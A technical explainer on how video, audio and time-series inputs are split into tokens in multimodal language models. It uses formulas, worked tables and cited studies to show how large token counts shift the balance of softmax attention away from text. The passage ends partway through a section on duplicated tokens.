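# How token counts from video, audio and time series affect the balance of attention in multimodal models

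## What are tokens and attention in a multimodal model?

A multimodal language model accepts images, video, sound, and sometimes graphs or sensor readings over time, as well as text. The language model at its core processes only sequences of vectors called tokens, each typically a list of a few thousand numbers. A text token represents a word or part of one, a video token a small patch of the picture over a frame or two, an audio token a slice of sound, and a time-series token a stretch of measurements. All these vectors have the same length, and the same attention mechanism processes them.

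### From a clip to a sequence

Suppose a user gives a multimodal model a four-second clip of a woman at a table with several cups on it and asks, "What colour is the cup the woman picks up first?" Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba whose weights anyone can download, is a convenient example of how a model processes this input. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the steps, and several later models have borrowed parts of Qwen3-VL.

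Software first samples frames from the clip, say eight, and cuts each into 16-by-16-pixel patches. An encoder, a neural network already trained on images, turns the patches into feature vectors. It combines information across patches, so the vector for a cup's handle also carries information about the hand next to it. Qwen3-VL's encoder takes frames in pairs. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026) inspected 16 open models in *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* and found that Qwen3-VL and seven others fuse every two frames into one grid of tokens. The other eight, including InternVL, give each frame its own grid.

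A small two-layer network called the projector (the Qwen team calls it a merger) then compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into a single vector of the width that the language model expects. At 448 × 448 pixels, each pair of frames produces 196 tokens, so the clip has 784 tokens, compared with about a dozen for the question.

A tokenizer splits the text of the question into pieces and looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each piece. The prompt also contains placeholders where the video belongs. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (Youtu Foundation Model Team, 2026) describes how a model built on Qwen3-VL's encoder replaces the placeholders' embeddings with the projected video features, producing one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) similarly says that in the older Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors go into the context "like the embedding of any other token". Qwen3-VL also puts a short text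 timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of video tokens. Its language model therefore receives a timestamp, 196 video tokens, another timestamp, 196 more video tokens, and so on, with the question at the end.

Qwen3-VL also takes features from intermediate layers of the encoder and adds them to the video positions in the first three layers of the language model. This gives the video tokens more information without increasing their number.

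Models process other inputs in much the same way. In *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), an audio adapter projects sound into the sequence, and a video with a soundtrack becomes frames interleaved with one-second segments of audio. According to *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), models for time series and graphs also combine an encoder with a learned interface. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) instead converts images and audio into discrete codes and adds those codes to the vocabulary. This makes little difference to attention, because the codes still occupy positions in the same sequence as the text.

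### How attention divides a fixed total

Attention is the step in which tokens pass information to one another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, around the following version of it. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, it compares the query of token $i$ with the key of each token $j$, which gives a score called a logit:

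$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Without the division, long vectors would produce very large scores, which make training difficult. The softmax function then turns the logits into weights, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

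Attention weights are all positive and sum to 1, so a token can only gain weight if other tokens lose some.

A four-token example shows how this works. The first two tokens are video tokens from the same patch of blank wall, and the last two are the words "what" and "colour". The query comes from "colour", each key has four entries (so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$), and the dot products are invented.

| Token | Dot product | Logit | Exponential | Weight |
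|---|---|---|---|---|
| video 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 8.3% |
| video 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 8.3% |
| "what" | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 22.5% |
| "colour" | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 61.0% |

The exponentials add up to 12.11, and each weight is one exponential divided by that sum. The two text tokens together have an attention share of about 83%, and the two video tokens about 17%.

Each layer of a model runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices and softmax. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the result goes to the next layer. Attention to the video therefore has a separate value for each head, layer and query, and published numbers are usually averages over many of these values. An average of 50% could come from every head putting half its weight on the video, or from half the heads putting all their weight on it and the rest putting none.

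Language models also apply a causal mask, which sets the logit of every later token to minus infinity. This makes the later token's weight zero, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the cup example, the question follows the clip, so the language model processes the video tokens without information about what the user will ask. It can select the relevant patches only when it processes the question's tokens or writes its answer.

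In current models, many layers no longer use softmax attention over the whole sequence. According to Qwen, the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-9B are arranged in groups of four, with three layers of linear attention followed by one layer of full softmax attention with 16 query heads. The linear layers compress the history into a state of fixed size. *Youtu-VL 2.0* uses the same 3:1 pattern, and in the final stage of training its remaining attention layers become sparse, so each query attends only to a limited selection of earlier positions. Weights that sum to 1 over all the tokens exist only in full softmax layers, so measurements of attention share cover a quarter of the layers in a model like Qwen3.5-9B and all of them in the older models that most studies use.

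### The alternative: separate layers for the other input

The main alternative to putting all inputs in one sequence is cross-attention, in which dedicated layers take queries from the text and keys and values from the other input. The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) treats Flamingo as the representative model of this kind.

Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, write the two designs side by side. Suppose an image with tokens $y_1 \dots y_N$ arrives after text token $x_K$, and the current query comes from a later text token $x_T$. With everything in one sequence, a single softmax runs over

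$$x_1 \dots x_K,\; y_1 \dots y_N,\; x_{K+1} \dots x_T$$

With cross-attention there are two softmaxes, one over $x_1 \dots x_T$ and one over $y_1 \dots y_N$, and the model typically adds their outputs.

If the four tokens from the table go through the cross-attention design with the same logits, "what" gets 27% of the text softmax and "colour" gets 73%, regardless of how many video tokens there are. The video tokens compete only with each other, so two would get a half each and twenty would get a twentieth each. Cross-attention therefore prevents video from crowding out text by competing for the same total, but a single video token can still get very little attention.

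*MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of this type from the OpenMOSS Team. Of its 48 layers, 12 are cross-attention layers that read the visual tokens, and the other 36 operate on text alone. Each frame adds only a few timestamp tokens and one placeholder to the text sequence. A learned gate on each cross-attention layer controls how much of the visual output reaches the text. Such a model therefore still balances the two inputs, but a share of attention doesn't measure that balance.

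Developers have favored different designs at different times. *NVLM* (2024) describes a model family with single-sequence, cross-attention, and hybrid versions. The single sequence has since become dominant, and cross-attention models have tended to do worse, particularly at reading charts and documents. Böhle and colleagues suspected that much of this gap came from differences in training. When they trained both designs on the same data, the gap shrank to a few percent on most benchmarks, and in a simulated live-captioning test cross-attention handled 6.8 frames a second, compared with 1.2 for the single sequence. Even so, most open-weight models put everything in one sequence, where text and video compete directly for attention.

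### Redundancy

The number of tokens matters more when tokens repeat each other, as many do. Redundancy is the degree to which a token repeats what other tokens carry, and information density, roughly its opposite, is the amount of distinct content per token.

An experiment on training image encoders gives a feel for the difference between pictures and text. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hid patches of an image and trained a network to reconstruct them from the rest. Hiding 75% of the patches worked well. BERT, a language model trained by a similar fill-in-the-gap method, typically hides 15% of the text. The explanation that He and colleagues offer is that a missing patch often follows from its neighbours with little understanding of the scene, whereas a missing word usually doesn't. (This is indirect evidence, since the best ratio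 for training isn't a measurement of information. But the gap is large.)

A model such as LLaVA-OneVision uses 196 tokens for each frame of the clip. The question has only ten words, and changing "first" to "last" may change the answer. But when two neighbouring frames are half a second apart, most of the second frame's tokens show the same table and wall as the first. *LLMC+* (2025) reports that LLaVA-OneVision's tokens resemble others within the same frame and those at the same position in other frames. *OTT-Vid* (2026) calls these spatial and temporal redundancy. Token inflation occurs when a model uses many more tokens for an input than its distinct information requires.

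Similar tokens aren't always redundant, as *OTT-Vid* also cautions. The two frames might differ only in the few patches where the woman's fingers close on a handle, and those patches answer the question. Frames also stop resembling each other quite quickly. Zhao and colleagues measured the similarity of frames in long videos and found a median of 0.28 for frames one second apart, 0.15 at two seconds and 0.09 at three, by which point they look about as unrelated as frames from two different videos. Even 256 frames spread over a one-hour video are 14 seconds apart. So a short clip sampled twice a second is full of near-duplicates, while a film sampled to fit a token budget may have almost none between frames, even if it takes up as many token positions.

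### Two meanings of "crowding out"

The extra tokens may upset the balance of attention and affect the model's answers. Describing this as "crowding out" can cause confusion because the term has two meanings. It can mean that the non-text tokens together take attention away from the text. This is a claim about attention share, the fraction of a query's total attention that goes to all tokens of one kind. It can also mean that each non-text token gets too little attention, which is a claim about per-token attention, the share divided by the number of tokens of that kind.

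Both complaints can be true of the same model, even though they sound like opposites. In a version of the four-token example with a longer video, there are 20 tokens of blank wall instead of two, all with a logit of 0, and the text is unchanged.

| | 2 video tokens | 20 video tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All text tokens together | 83.5% | 33.6% |
| All video tokens together | 16.5% | 66.4% |
| Average text token | 41.7% | 16.8% |
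| Average video token | 8.3% | 3.3% |

The video tokens together now get most of the attention, leaving less for the text, but each video token gets less than half of what it had before. Whether this lower weight per token does harm depends on what the tokens show. Twenty tokens showing the same wall contribute nearly the same value vector, so their small weights add up to a strong signal about the wall. If only one of the twenty showed the cup, at the same logit, it would get 3.3% of the attention, while the nineteen wall tokens would get 63% in total.

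Wu and colleagues found this combination in real models. They averaged attention from the generated answer to the input over all heads in the last two layers. For VideoLLaMA3-7B, an open-weight video model, the inputs averaged about 15 text tokens and 2,339 video tokens. Video received 51% of the attention in total and text 49%, but each text token received about 3.7% and each video token about 0.024%. The per-token gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with images, where some 3,600 image tokens shared 54% of the attention and about 119 text tokens shared the rest.

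Wu and colleagues define a Modality Dominance Index (MDI) as the average attention per text token divided by the average per non-text token. It is about 158 for VideoLLaMA3-7B in those layers. In the toy example, it is 5 in both columns because the logits stayed the same, even though the video's share of attention quadrupled. Text dominance means an MDI above 1, which can occur even when the video receives most of the attention. Wu and colleagues use the index to diagnose where attention goes, not to measure how much an input matters causally, so a high MDI doesn't by itself show that the model neglected the video when it answered.

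## How many tokens do video, sound and time series take, compared with text?

The inputs that Wu and colleagues measured in VideoLLaMA3-7B averaged 2,339 video tokens and 15 text tokens. Much of that gap comes from how software splits each kind of input into tokens. A text tokenizer has a vocabulary of common character strings, so a frequent word takes one token and a rare surname takes several. The text count therefore depends on the wording, whereas the count for video, sound and time series depends on size and duration. At the same settings, a minute of blank wall takes as many tokens as a minute of football, and a minute of silence takes as many as a minute of speech.

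### Video: frames, patches and merging

The software first chooses frames, either at a fixed rate (two a second, say) or as a fixed number at even intervals. Suppose it keeps $T$ frames of $H \times W$ pixels. If each patch is $p$ pixels wide, the projector merges $m \times m$ patches into one token, and the encoder fuses $u$ frames into one grid, then the number of video tokens is

$$N_{\text{video}} = \frac{T}{u} \times \frac{H}{p\,m} \times \frac{W}{p\,m}$$

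with each factor rounded to a whole number.

Published counts don't always agree with this formula. Huo and Li (2026), in *TTF*, put Qwen3-VL at 8,192 tokens for 32 frames of 448 × 448 pixels, which is about 2.6 times too many. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes the 2 × 2 merge, and a configuration file for the same model family on Hugging Face lists 16-pixel patches and two frames per grid. Each token therefore covers a 32-pixel square in a pair of frames:

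$$\frac{32}{2} \times \frac{448}{32} \times \frac{448}{32} = 16 \times 14 \times 14 = 3{,}136$$

Zhao and colleagues also count about 3,000 tokens for 32 frames on this model. (Their setting caps each grid at 448² pixels. A widescreen frame under that cap comes to roughly 18 × 10 tokens, which would explain why their number is slightly lower.)

The figure of 8,192 is 32 frames × 256 tokens. A frame's grid has 256 tokens if the patches are 14 pixels wide, as in older Qwen-VL models, and multiplying by 32 instead of 16 ignores the fusing of frames in pairs. The figure is correct for InternVL3.5, which divides each frame into 32 × 32 patches, merges them 2 × 2 and doesn't pair frames, but not for the model it was attributed to. The same 32 frames take 4,096 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, which has 14-pixel patches but pairs frames. *LearnPruner* (Takezoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they take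 6,272 tokens in LLaVA-OneVision, at 196 per frame. Token counts for still images vary even more. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens for a picture, while LLaVA-NeXT cuts large pictures into sub-images and can use 2,880.

Frame rate matters at least as much. The *Qwen3_5CausalLMPreprocessor layer* in Keras, a software library that includes the newer Qwen3.5, samples two frames a second by default, which means one grid a second. Its patch and merge sizes are the same as Qwen3-VL's, so video at 448 × 448 pixels takes 196 tokens a second, 11,760 a minute and 1.4 million for a two-hour film. That is several times Qwen3-VL's context of 256,000 tokens.

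Developers therefore cap the number of frames and tokens. In most of its video tests, the Qwen team sampled Qwen3-VL's input at two frames a second but never used more than 2,048 frames or 224,000 video tokens. The frame cap takes effect after 17 minutes, and in a two-hour film the frames are 3.5 seconds apart. At 2,048 frames, which make 1,024 grids, the token cap limits each grid to about 219 tokens on average, although the settings allow 640 or more for a single frame.

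Some training software makes this trade automatically. VeOmni's *Multimodal Data Processing*, a guide to one such package, describes a budget of pixels for the whole video:

$$\text{pixels per frame} = \frac{\text{total pixels}}{T} \times u$$

A budget of 4,096 tokens, each covering 32 × 32 pixels in a pair of frames, covers either 32 frames of 512 × 512 pixels or 128 frames of 256 × 256. There is usually a minimum frame size, which is 65,536 pixels (256 × 256) in Keras' *Qwen3_5VideoConverter*. Once frames reach that size, the software stops shrinking them, and extra frames add tokens again. So an experiment with "more frames" may have used more tokens, or it may have spread the same number over more frames at lower resolution.

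Qwen3-VL's timestamps also add text tokens. If each timestamp takes about six tokens, 16 grids come with about a hundred, which is more than many questions contain. A measurement that counts all text together includes these timestamp tokens.

Every step in this chain discards something. Sampling drops whatever happens between frames, and resizing blurs small print. The effect of fusing two frames is harder to see, so Zhao and colleagues examined the weights that do it. If the encoder applies weights $W_0$ to frame $x_a$ and $W_1$ to frame $x_b$, the result is equal to a sum term plus a difference term:

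$$W_0 x_a + W_1 x_b = \tfrac{1}{2}(W_0 + W_1)(x_a + x_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(W_0 - W_1)(x_a - x_b)$$

In Qwen3-VL the two sets of weights are nearly identical. The size of $W_0 - W_1$ is only 3.5% of the size of $W_0 + W_1$, and this ratio is below 10% in all eight models of this type. The second term almost vanishes, so each token encodes the sum of two frames. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the frames in each pair, or replaced both with their average, accuracy in Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.1V changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points on videos with frames more than two seconds apart. In the clip with the cups, a hand reaching for a cup and then closing around it half a second later could end up in the same tokens, with very little to show which came first.

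### Sound: spectrogram, convolution and pooling

Audio usually arrives as a waveform with 16,000 samples a second. A typical first step is to convert it into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has at each pitch. The code for Qwen3-Omni in MaxText, a library for training language models, does this by moving a window of 400 samples (25 milliseconds) along the waveform 160 samples (10 milliseconds) at a time. Each position gives one column of the spectrogram, so there are 100 columns a second.

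The encoder then reduces their number. Convolution layers with a stride of 2 produce one output for every two inputs, and some models also pool neighbouring vectors into one. For a recording of $D$ seconds with sample rate $r$, hop $h$, total convolution stride $c$ and pooling factor $g$,

$$N_{\text{audio}} = D \times \frac{r}{h} \times \frac{1}{c\,g}$$

With $r/h = 100$, a stride of 2 leaves 50 vectors a second. Pooling them in pairs leaves 25, and pooling them in fours leaves 12.5. Current models use between 12.5 and 25 tokens a second, or 750 to 1,500 for a minute of speech (Park, Li and Qiu, 2026, *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*).

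Their figures for individual models fit the formula. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B can fit 21.8 minutes of audio in its context. At 25 tokens a second, that is 32,700 tokens, just under the common context length of 32,768. In Qwen3-Omni-30B, a 21-second clip takes 276 tokens, or about 13 a second, which matches the result of halving 100 to 50, then 25, then 12.5, rounded up to 13.

Someone who speaks 150 words a minute produces about 200 text tokens a minute, so speech takes roughly four to seven times as many tokens as its transcript. Some of the excess is not token inflation, because the audio tokens can also carry the speaker's voice, the tone and the noise in the room, which a transcript omits. Converting the sound to tokens mostly loses fine timing, since each token stands for 40 to 80 milliseconds, and the phase of the sound waves, which spectrograms of this kind leave out.

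The fixed rate produces redundant tokens. A five-second pause takes between 63 and 125 tokens, and so does an unchanging five-second organ note. A transcript would contain no tokens for the pause.

### Time series: patches or digits

Time-series encoders cut a series into short stretches, also called patches. If a series has $L$ measurements and a patch of $p$ points begins every $s$ points, then

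$$N_{\text{series}} = \left\lfloor \frac{L - p}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

A window of 512 points with $p = 16$ and $s = 8$ gives 63 patches, or 64 if the software first pads the end of the series by one stride, as the widely used PatchTST encoder does. Because the stride is half the patch length, nearly every measurement appears in two tokens, which makes the tokens partly redundant whatever the data. *OpenTSLM* (2026), which presents a family of language models for medical signals, avoids this with patches that don't overlap. The count is then $L/p$, or 32 for the same window and patch length. For series with several channels, *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as $N = P \times C$, for $P$ patches in each of $C$ channels.

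The simpler method is to write the numbers out as text. If each value has three digits and a comma, and every character is a separate token, the 512 values take 2,048 tokens, more than thirty times as many as the overlapping patches. A tokenizer that packs three digits into one token would halve this. A ten-second electrocardiogram with 12 leads and 500 measurements a second has 60,000 values, which take about 3,750 tokens as patches of 16 points, or 240,000 tokens as text with one token per character.

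Unlike patches, text keeps every value exactly. OpenTSLM's encoder takes numbers between −1 and 1, so the series has to be rescaled. This removes the original units, and the prompt has to supply the mean, standard deviation and time scale in words. TimeOmni-o1 has a special token for such statistics. Without it, the language model couldn't distinguish a small ripple from the same ripple at ten times the size. Even with that token, the patches only approximate the series, and a fine-tuned language model that read the digits did better in the two of 12 domains where questions asked for exact values from short series.

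The count also doesn't have to grow in proportion to the length of the series. TimeOmni-o1 groups its $N$ patches into $W$ windows and summarizes each window in a fixed number of tokens, where

$$W = \min(W_{\min} + b \log_2 N,\; W_{\max})$$

Doubling the length of the recording adds only $b$ windows, and once $W$ reaches its maximum, longer recordings get wider windows instead of more windows. One version of OpenTSLM compresses a series of any length into a fixed number of vectors, which its language model reads through cross-attention. Both designs save tokens but lose detail in long recordings.

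### How much do the tokens repeat?

The best measurements are for video. Zhao and colleagues measured the similarity between frames in 400 long videos and 380 short clips, using a score that is robust to changes in brightness and shifts of the whole picture. As a baseline, pairs of frames from different videos had a median score of 0.05, and 99% scored below 0.105. Frames from the same long video fall to that level within two to three seconds. Short clips change more slowly, and frames eight seconds apart still had a median score of 0.14.

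From this they estimate how many distinct moments a set of frames contains. If $T$ frames are $\Delta t$ seconds apart, and frames less than two seconds apart belong to the same moment, then

$$n = T \times \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta t}{2}\right)$$

With 32 frames, the median was 5.1 moments in TempCompass and 5.9 in MVBench, or about six frames per moment. Both benchmarks consist mostly of short clips. In Video-MME and LongVideoBench, where most videos are long, the median was 32 moments, or one per frame. Sampling more frames only partly changes this, because even with 256 frames, 49% of the questions in these two benchmarks concern videos whose frames are more than two seconds apart.

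This score compares only small grey thumbnails, though, and doesn't account for what they show. An interview that cuts back and forth between two faces would produce a new "moment" at each cut, even though the same two people are sitting in the same chairs. The estimate probably misses a good deal of repetition in long videos, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as a proxy.

Huo and Li looked at individual tokens instead. In each video, they chose the frame closest to the average as an anchor, then compared every token in the other frames with the anchor's tokens at the same position and the eight positions around it. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. With Qwen3-VL-8B on MVBench, about 54% of all video tokens had a similarity above 0.8 with at least one of those anchor tokens, and about 67% had one above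 0.7.

They report that the model kept 99.5% of its accuracy after they removed 67% of the tokens. But the 99.5% matches only the Video-MME result (64.0 against 64.3). They measured the 67% on MVBench, where accuracy fell from 68.4 to 63.0. MVBench has many questions about motion, so some of the removed tokens evidently carried information that the anchor lacked, even though they closely resembled it.

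One of OpenTSLM's example prompts describes a time series of 24 hours of heart-rate data at 50 measurements a second. That is 4.3 million values, or 270,000 patches of 16 points. Each patch covers about a third of a second, in which a heart rate hardly changes, so neighbouring patches are nearly identical. In a periodic signal such as an electrocardiogram, neighbouring patches may look quite different, but each beat is nearly a copy of the one before. Software that merges only neighbouring tokens would miss this repetition. Keeping one beat and dropping the rest might remove the single irregular beat that the cardiologist wants to find.

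### The counts side by side

The table gives token counts per minute where possible. The video count leaves out timestamps, and the two text counts are based on the assumptions above of 150 spoken words a minute and four tokens for each written number.

| Input | What sets the count | Example | Tokens | Main source of redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The wording | Transcript of one minute of speech | about 200 | Repeated phrases |
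| Video in Qwen3-VL | Frames and pixels | One minute, 2 frames a second, 448 × 448 | 11,760 | Static scenes |
| Sound | Duration | One minute | 750–1,500 | Silence, sustained sounds |
| Time series as patches | Points, patch length, stride, channels | 512 points, patch 16, stride 8 | 63 | Overlap, smooth or periodic signals |
| Time series as digits | Points and digits per value | 512 values | 2,048 | Neighbouring values with the same leading digits |

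A one-minute video of someone talking to the camera takes nearly 12,000 video tokens and around 1,000 audio tokens, while a transcript of the speech takes 200 text tokens.

### Text as a picture

Numbers like these support the common view, shared by Takezoe and colleagues, that visual content is much less dense in information than text. That seems right for ordinary photographs and video, but low density isn't inherent to image tokens, as a picture of a printed page shows.

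In *Text or Pixels?*, Li, Lan and Zhou (2025) typeset long passages as images and gave them to two models along with a short question as text. The models had to find a number hidden in each passage. For each image size, Li and colleagues kept adding text until accuracy fell more than three percentage points below what the model achieved with the passage as text. The table shows how much text fit before that happened, with the ratio of image tokens to text tokens in brackets.

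| Image size in pixels | Text tokens that fit | Image tokens, GPT-4.1-mini | Image tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 × 800 | about 1,280 | 783 (0.61) | 635 (0.49) |
| 600 × 1,000 | about 1,760 | 998 (0.57) | 782 (0.44) |
| 750 × 1,000 | about 2,360 | 1,258 (0.53) | 998 (0.42) |

So the image took about half as many tokens as the words printed on it. The counts for Qwen2.5-VL also closely match the patch formula. If each token covers 28 × 28 pixels, the three images should take 21 × 29 = 609, 21 × 36 = 756 and 27 × 36 = 972 tokens. Each published count is exactly 26 higher, presumably because of a fixed overhead.

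Finding one number is an easy test of compression, since the model could misread most of the passage without penalty. Li and colleagues therefore also tried summarizing news articles, where any sentence may matter. GPT-4.1-mini received 225 tokens instead of 693, and its score for overlap with a human-written summary (ROUGE-L) fell from 16.3 to 15.3. Qwen2.5-VL received 279 instead of 726, and its score fell from 17.7 to 15.5. Some information was evidently lost, although at similar rates of compression the images did better than two methods that delete words from the text. Accuracy on the number-finding task also dropped sharply once the print got too dense for the image size, especially in Qwen2.5-VL.

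Non-text tokens are therefore not inherently sparse. In the largest image, a 28-pixel square held more than two text tokens' worth of print, while the same square of blank wall would hold almost nothing and still take one token. Density also depends on the size of the print. At twice the width and height, the smallest of these pages would take about 2,450 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, nearly double the 1,290 that the same words take as text. Park and colleagues also use pages of print, to compare how much attention a passage gets when it is presented as an image or as audio.

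## What happens to softmax attention when redundant tokens are added?

How much attention a kind of token gets depends on how many of those tokens there are and how high their logits are. The trade-off is easiest to see if every token of one kind has the same logit. Suppose a query can attend to $n_{\text{text}}$ text tokens with logit $s_{\text{text}}$ and $n_{\text{non}}$ non-text tokens with logit $s_{\text{non}}$. The attention share of the non-text tokens is

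$$A_{\text{non}} = \frac{n_{\text{non}}\,e^{s_{\text{non}}}}{n_{\text{non}}\,e^{s_{\text{non}}} + n_{\text{text}}\,e^{s_{\text{text}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{n_{\text{text}}}{n_{\text{non}}}\,e^{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = s_{\text{text}} - s_{\text{non}}$$

### The logit gap that text needs

Text keeps half of the attention when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which happens at

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{n_{\text{non}}}{n_{\text{text}}}$$

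In Wu and colleagues' image test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the inputs averaged 3,584 image tokens and about 119 text tokens, or about 30 image tokens per text token. If scores are uniform within each modality, text receives as much total attention as the image only when each text token's pre-softmax score is ln 30.1, or about 3.4, higher than each image token's.

| Gap $\Delta$ | Text share | Image share | Attention per text token ÷ per image token |
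|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 96.8% | 1 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 91.7% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 19.7% | 80.3% | 7.4 |
| 3.4 | 50% | 50% | 30 |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | 148 |

The required gap grows slowly because softmax exponentiates the logits. Doubling the number of image tokens adds 0.69 to the gap, and a tenfold increase adds 2.3. The same 119 text tokens would need a gap of 7.5 against the 224,000 video tokens that the Qwen team allowed in its tests of Qwen3-VL.

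Real attention heads give every token its own logit, but the formula still holds if we replace each group's logit with the logarithm of the average exponential of its tokens' logits. In *CAR*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) write the image's share of attention as $Z_V/(Z_T + Z_V)$, where $Z_V$ and $Z_T$ are the sums of the exponentials of the image and text tokens' logits. A few high logits can dominate such a sum. For example, an image token with a logit 8 above the others contributes as much as 2,981 of them.

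Average logits, the scores before softmax, are a poor guide to attention shares. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that the average logit was about 2.5 times as high for text tokens as for image tokens across 35 layers. This suggests that the model had learned to favor text tokens regardless of their number, but the ratio doesn't give the difference between the logits, which is what softmax depends on. Logits of 1 and 2.5 have the same ratio as logits of 2 and 5, but the first pair differs by 1.5 and the second by 3.

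### Dispersion: every weight shrinks

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a more general result about long inputs. Suppose all $n$ logits lie between two fixed numbers, $m$ and $M$. Then every attention weight $a_k$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-(M-m)} \;\le\; a_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{M-m}$$

Each softmax weight is one exponential divided by the sum of all $n$. If the logits lie between $m$ and $M$, the numerator is at most $e^M$ and the sum is at least $n e^m$, so the weight is at most $e^{M-m}/n$. Similarly, the numerator is at least $e^m$ and the sum is at most $n e^M$, so the weight is at least $e^{m-M}/n$. Since $M - m$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, up to a constant factor. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion.

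They also prove that the logits stay within fixed limits in an ordinary transformer with a finite vocabulary. The possible inputs form a finite set, the feed-forward layers are continuous, and attention only averages vectors, so no query or key can grow without limit, however long the input is. Tran, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, extend the result to other kinds of attention and point out that images also meet the condition, because each pixel has only finitely many values at a fixed resolution.

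How soon dispersion matters depends on the spread $M - m$. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in two of Google's open-weight Gemma language models by feeding them a code file of about 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Smallest spread of any head | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2.28 | 5.69 | 14.78 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.09 | 5.82 | 32.74 |

At the 2B model's average spread, a head that attends to 3,703 tokens (3,584 plus 119) can put at most 8% of its attention on any one of them. At the model's largest spread, this upper limit stays above 100% until the input has about 2.6 million tokens, so the lemma gives no useful limit for a head with that spread at ordinary lengths.

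The spread also limits how far a head can favor text. The average of 5.69 leaves room for the gap of 3.4 that the image test needs, but not for 7.5. With 224,000 video tokens and 119 text tokens, a head with that spread could give text at most 14% of its attention. (Gemma 2B is a text model reading code, so this is only a rough guide to multimodal models.)

Tran and colleagues suggest that attention disperses at much smaller token counts in language models than in vision models. They convert Gemma 2B's average spread into a ratio of about 295 between the largest and smallest possible weights, and compare it with an average ratio of 280,000 for MILA, an image classifier. But 295 is the exponential of an average spread, whereas 280,000 appears to be an ordinary average of ratios, which a few large values can dominate. The largest ratios in the two models are close, at 2.6 million and 3.2 million.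 MILA also uses linear attention instead of softmax. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about image tokens inside a language model.

Dispersion can cause errors. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head, on sets of up to 16 items, to find the item with the highest value and identify which of ten classes it belonged to. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024, and 12.4% with 16,384, barely better than guessing. The $1/n$ limit doesn't explain all of this decline. The values always lay between 0 and 1, so in larger sets the second-highest value was closer to the highest, which made the task itself harder.

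The lemma's $n$ counts all tokens together, so whether text or video loses attention depends on which one supplies the extra tokens. If the video gets longer while the question stays the same, the lemma implies that text's total share goes to zero, because a fixed number of text tokens have ever smaller weights. If the model instead writes a long chain of reasoning about one picture, the picture's share goes to zero. *Look on Demand* describes this second case as a source of lost visual attention. In both cases, the average weight shrinks for text tokens and for non-text tokens. Because the lemma applies to every token equally, it can't explain why one kind gets more attention per token than the other.

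### Exact copies within one head

Copying a token without changing any logit shows the effect of token count alone. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) note in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that any added token lowers the weight of every existing one under softmax. The new token's exponential increases the denominator while the existing numerators stay the same, so all the existing weights fall by the same factor and their ratios don't change.

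If a head sees every non-text token $r$ times, the non-text share becomes

$$A_{\text{non}}(r) = \frac{r Z_V}{Z_T + r Z_V}$$

The non-text share of attention rises with $r$. The average attention per non-text token is this share divided by $r\,n_{\text{non}}$, which cancels the $r$ in the numerator, so the ratio of attention per text token to attention per non-text token stays the same. The table starts from the example in which the 119 text tokens together get half the attention and the 3,584 image tokens get the other half.

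| Copies of the image | Image share | Text share | Average image token | Average text token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.0140% | 0.42% | 30 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 0.0070% | 0.21% | 30 |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 0.0025% | 0.08% | 30 |

As in the earlier cup example, text loses most of its share, yet the MDI for this head doesn't move.

In softmax attention, $s$ identical tokens with logit $z$ have the same influence as one token with logit $z + \ln s$, because $s\,e^{z} = e^{z + \ln s}$. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026), a method for making vision transformers faster, adds $\ln s$ to a token's logit when it merges $s$ patches into that token, so that the merged token keeps the influence of $s$ identical copies.

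It also matters which tokens repeat. Jiang and colleagues write a head's output as a mixture,

$$\text{output} = \sigma\,\bar{v}_{\text{img}} + (1 - \sigma)\,\bar{v}_{\text{txt}}$$

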